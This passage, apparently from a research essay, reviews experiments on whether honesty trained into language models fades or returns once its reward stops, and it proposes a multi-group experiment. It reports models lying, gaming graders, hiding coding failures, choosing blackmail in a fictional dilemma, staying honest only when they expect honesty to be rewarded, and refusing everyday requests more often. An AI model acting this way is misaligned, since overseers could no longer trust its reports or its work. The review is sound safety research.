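| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The unanswerable training problems were all mathematical, so the three larger models had extended what they learned to factual questions. The smallest model gained little, possibly because it said "I don't know" too rarely in training for the reward to strengthen that response.

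Accuracy on solvable problems fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on a set of 40 contest problems and by at most 3 on a larger set of 500. Faulty training problems may explain some of this loss. Another model had written the unanswerable versions, and the researchers found that about 13% of a sample were not properly unanswerable. If some of these still had a solution, the training rewarded the model for giving up on them.

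*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also found this decline in a broader comparison of 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises and some whose answers nobody knows. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

A model that stops giving an honest answer may still have the information needed to give it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent that a problem has no solution but don't include this in their answers. Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar with logic puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to tell whether a conclusion followed from the given facts. They later applied it, unchanged, to ten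 models that had almost entirely stopped giving the honest answer. Given one puzzle whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion didn't, the classifier still ranked the two correctly 92 to 99% of the time. The models still represented the distinction they had stopped reporting, so a developer would not have to teach it again from scratch.

### Ordinary training after honesty training

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to the clinical sequence of teaching a behavior and then ending its reward. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a "constitution" of five rules. Three were to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation, and the other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. They first trained the model on documents about the rules and on answers that followed them. Another model then judged its answers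 against the constitution and rewarded those that complied.

Next, the researchers ended this reward and trained two versions of the model to fix software bugs. They protected the tests from tampering and did not deliberately reward cheating or lying. On MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model states things it doesn't believe, lying rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in one version and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other.

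This looks like resurgence, since lying rose without any deliberate reward after the reward for honesty ended. But by then, little of the learned honesty remained. Lying had fallen early in the constitution training, then returned to nearly its original rate while the judge was still rewarding honesty. The researchers also did not give the original model the same bug-fixing training, which might increase lying in any model, and they did only one run per version. After a different course of training that did reward cheating on code, the second version lied 20.0% of the time, less than after the honest bug-fixing, so differences of a few percentage points may mean little.

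The arbitrary preferences give clearer evidence, because the original model rarely showed them. After the constitution training, both versions almost always chose an American company over a foreign one. After bug-fixing, they did so only 59.5% and 77.0% of the time. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived the different kinds of later training. So one trained behavior can fade while another lasts, even when the reward for both stops at the same time. A developer who finds that a model still refuses dangerous requests can't assume that it is still as honest.

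Other teams report that honest behavior lasts better. As Khursheed and colleagues recount, Schoen and colleagues trained models in 2025 to reason from written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. Further training in other abilities weakened the effect only slightly, though that training did not reward the opposite behavior.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used documents about the company's constitution and stories about admirable AIs to cut a model's rate of choosing blackmail in a fictional dilemma from 65% to 19%. They report that improvements of this kind did not fade during later reinforcement learning, and that alignment continued to improve. But Khursheed and colleagues describe that later stage as harmlessness training. If good behavior was still earning rewards, the result shows that the gains last while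 rewards continue, which is a much easier test than whether they last after rewards stop.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the aligned action, a second copy on documents in which AIs misbehaved, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the copy with good examples still did best and the copy with bad examples did worst. On more realistic tests of chat and independent work, the good examples gave no consistent advantage over the bad ones. The later training may have removed a broad benefit, or the documents may never have produced one. The study also didn't test a reduction in reward, because the documents taught by example.

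### When later training teaches the old behavior again

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) claims that the more deeply developers align a model, the faster it returns to its earlier behavior, an effect the paper calls "rebound". *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to the amount of data. A model learns from far more text before alignment than during it, so the earlier text still influences it more. Models that had seen more good examples behaved better at first but got worse faster when developers trained them on bad ones.

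In clinical terms, this is a relapse after the old behavior is rewarded again. The developers fine-tuned the models directly on the behavior that alignment had suppressed, so the speed of its return doesn't show what would have happened if they had only stopped rewarding the good behavior.

The calculation that long honesty training slows a later decline was for policy-gradient training, in which a model learns only from its own responses, so rebound under supervised fine-tuning need not contradict it. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the dishonest answers. For a simple choice between honesty and hiding, each such answer lowers the log-odds of honesty in proportion to h, the probability of an honest answer. In policy-gradient training, the change is proportional to h(1 − h). For a model that is honest 99.9% of the time, h is 0.999 and h(1 − h) is about 0.001. Very high honesty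 therefore gives little protection against dishonest examples in supervised fine-tuning. The theory still needs the pull of the original text to explain why deeper alignment would make the return faster.

Another experiment found that earlier training helped. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice and did the same to a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

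| Measure | Without reinforcement learning | With rewarded traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training did little to stop the model from learning the bad advice, but much more to stop the damage from spreading to other subjects. The comparison can't show that the rewarded traits were responsible, because the other model was trained without any of the reinforcement learning, most of which was unrelated to those traits.

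Khursheed and colleagues also found that a directly rewarded behavior returns. They rewarded their constitution-trained models for answering harmful requests worded in a particular style. After 60 training steps, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps, the rates were nearly the same. A model trained without the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so the rule did not cause it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data could override what a model had learned from documents.

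### Does continued reward protect honesty?

Developers can keep a few honesty tasks in later training, just as parents who can't reward every request can still reward some. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by using 5% of a reinforcement-learning run to reward beneficial traits in conversations. A comparison model got the same amount of training without these conversations. The model trained with them scored better on 44 of 53 tests it had not trained on, including tests of honesty and deception. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

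In a further control, the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. Conversations about honesty were therefore not enough without rewards for honest behavior. Those rewards had a small downside, raising the model's refusals of everyday requests from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Continued reward for honesty had less effect when other training tasks rewarded cheating. Khursheed and colleagues used about a quarter of each training step for questions about the constitution, while the coding tasks rewarded cheating. The models cheated on code as much as models trained on ordinary chat in place of those questions. On written tasks, however, the two models trained on constitution questions gamed the grading 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both models trained on chat. The written tasks were more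 like the constitution questions, which were also single written exchanges. A developer who wants a model to be honest in coding tasks should therefore keep some rewards for honesty in those tasks.

There is also a theoretical reason to keep old examples. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyze a learner that counts how often each choice has earned a reward. If good conduct has been rewarded 100 times and training then rewards only finishing the task, the learner needs 100 task-only rewards, leaving aside its starting assumptions, before it is as likely to break the rule as to keep it. After 1,000 rewards for good conduct, it needs 1,000. But after 100 rewards for good conduct and only 10 for finishing the task, it already breaks the rule about 9% of the time.

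A learner that remembers only its last 50 rewards becomes equally likely to choose the old behavior or the newly rewarded one after 25 new rewards, however long its earlier training. Ordinary policy-gradient training keeps no record of past rewards. A developer can provide one by mixing earlier tasks into later training, and Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks also suggest that retaining experience matters. These networks are much simpler than language models, so we can't tell from them how many old examples a developer would need to keep.

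### Honesty that depends on what the grader wants

A model can also stay honest only where it expects honesty to be rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training for general abilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on documents stating that graders reward finishing the task, and another on documents stating that graders reward honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

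| Version of the model | Broke the promise, grader rewards the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If a kept promise counts as the response, Browning's discrimination index is 0.56 for the early version and 0.88 for the late one; the ideal is 0.5. The late version responds to its belief about the grader much as a child responds to the green and red cards.

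These versions had not been through honesty training, so the experiment shows that training for other abilities can make honesty conditional, but it does not show what happens to honesty that a developer has taught. Højmark and colleagues cite Schoen's group on that question. The group's training against covert actions carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Some of the good behavior that seemed to persist in other studies could therefore have appeared only because the models could recognize the tests.

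Jagadeesh and colleagues partly checked for this with 16 tests built from real use of OpenAI's products. Their model still did better than the comparison model on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points instead of 9.1. The 16 tests measured different things from the other 37, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the model was behaving better because it detected that it was being tested.

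### The closest experiment to schedule thinning

Bottman and Oblomkov come closest to a planned reduction in an honesty reward. In their puzzles, a dishonest answer always earned a small reward, while an honest answer earned a larger one only if the model's supporting work was valid. At first, an honest attempt earned three times as much on average as a dishonest answer. After 100 training steps, they made a single cut, to a level at which the original model would have earned 0.95 times as much by being honest. By then, the model's supporting work was valid 87% of the time, up from 77%, so honesty still earned 1.06 times as much.

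| Training steps after the cut | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0% |
| 11–20 | 0.8% |
| 21–40 | 8.3% |
| 41–60 | 8.0% |
| 61–80 | 3.5% |
| 81–100 | 1.8% |

The dishonesty was not an old habit returning, because the model had been about 99% honest before any of this training and dishonest answers earned a reward throughout. Dishonest answers did rise and then decline, as behavior usually does in resurgence.

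Starting with a generous reward helped the model stay honest after the reward was cut. On regular tests after the cut, it gave the honest answer 89 to 99% of the time. In four runs that began at the lower reward, honesty fell to 6 to 48% before recovering to 68 to 85%. On harder puzzles, three runs with a generous phase ended 78 to 82% honest, compared with 20 to 47% for three runs without one. In another run, the generous phase rewarded honest answers at random, so the model's supporting work did not improve. After the same cut, honesty in that run fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

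Rewards can also be too generous. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded two coding models at the same generous ratio for finding bugs, the models began to report bugs in programs that had none. They correctly accepted 80% and 74% of the working programs before training, but only 45% and 52% after 100 steps. A developer who rewards admissions of failure very generously may similarly end up with a model that admits to failures it hasn't had.

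Other researchers have varied such rewards during training to improve the final model. Arora and colleagues, for example, tested a method that keeps the reward for a safe fallback at a fixed multiple of the model's current success rate. No published study seems to have established honesty with a full reward, then lowered that reward in planned steps while dishonesty earned nothing, and compared the result with models that kept the full reward.

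### An experiment that would test for resurgence

Such an experiment would need only a small open model and a set of coding tasks, and it could follow the three-phase test. In the first phase, weak tests would reward one way of hiding a failure, such as submitting a program that works only on the visible examples and calling it finished. In the second, strong tests would end that reward, and every honest admission would earn a reward of 1, until hiding had fallen by at least 85%. The groups would differ mainly in the third phase. Hiding would still earn nothing in that phase, and working programs would still earn their reward, except as noted in the table.

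| Group | Third phase | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | Admissions still earn 1 | How much hiding changes with further training alone |
| Sudden loss | Admissions earn nothing | Whether hiding returns when it is unrewarded |
| No history | Sudden loss, in a model that never earned rewards for hiding | Whether the return depends on the old reward |
| Failures only | Sudden loss, using only tasks the model can't solve | Whether rewards for true reports of success cause the return |
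| Hiding pays | Sudden loss, but hiding earns rewards again | How resurgence differs from ordinary relearning |
| Small steps | The reward falls gradually from 1 to 0.1 | Whether gradual thinning helps |
| One large step | The reward falls at once to 0.1 | How a sudden cut to the same reward compares |
| Occasional reward | One admission in ten, chosen at random, earns 1 | Whether rarer rewards protect honesty better than smaller ones |

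The researchers should also count a second form of hiding that never earned a reward, which would serve the same purpose as the other key in Epstein's pigeon experiment. The best evidence of resurgence would be that the old form increases more than the second form, and only in models that were once rewarded for the old form.

The researchers could separate resurgence from the pull of a reference model by repeating the sudden-loss group with and without the penalty for moving away from that model. They would need to train long enough to see whether hiding fades or settles at a steady rate.

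Each group would need several runs, because in one of Bottman and Oblomkov's conditions near the threshold, two runs that differed only in random seed ended 76% and 35% honest. The researchers should report raw rates of hiding as well as proportions of baseline, and count false admissions on tasks the model had solved. They should also test honesty on prompts with no sign that anyone will check the answer.
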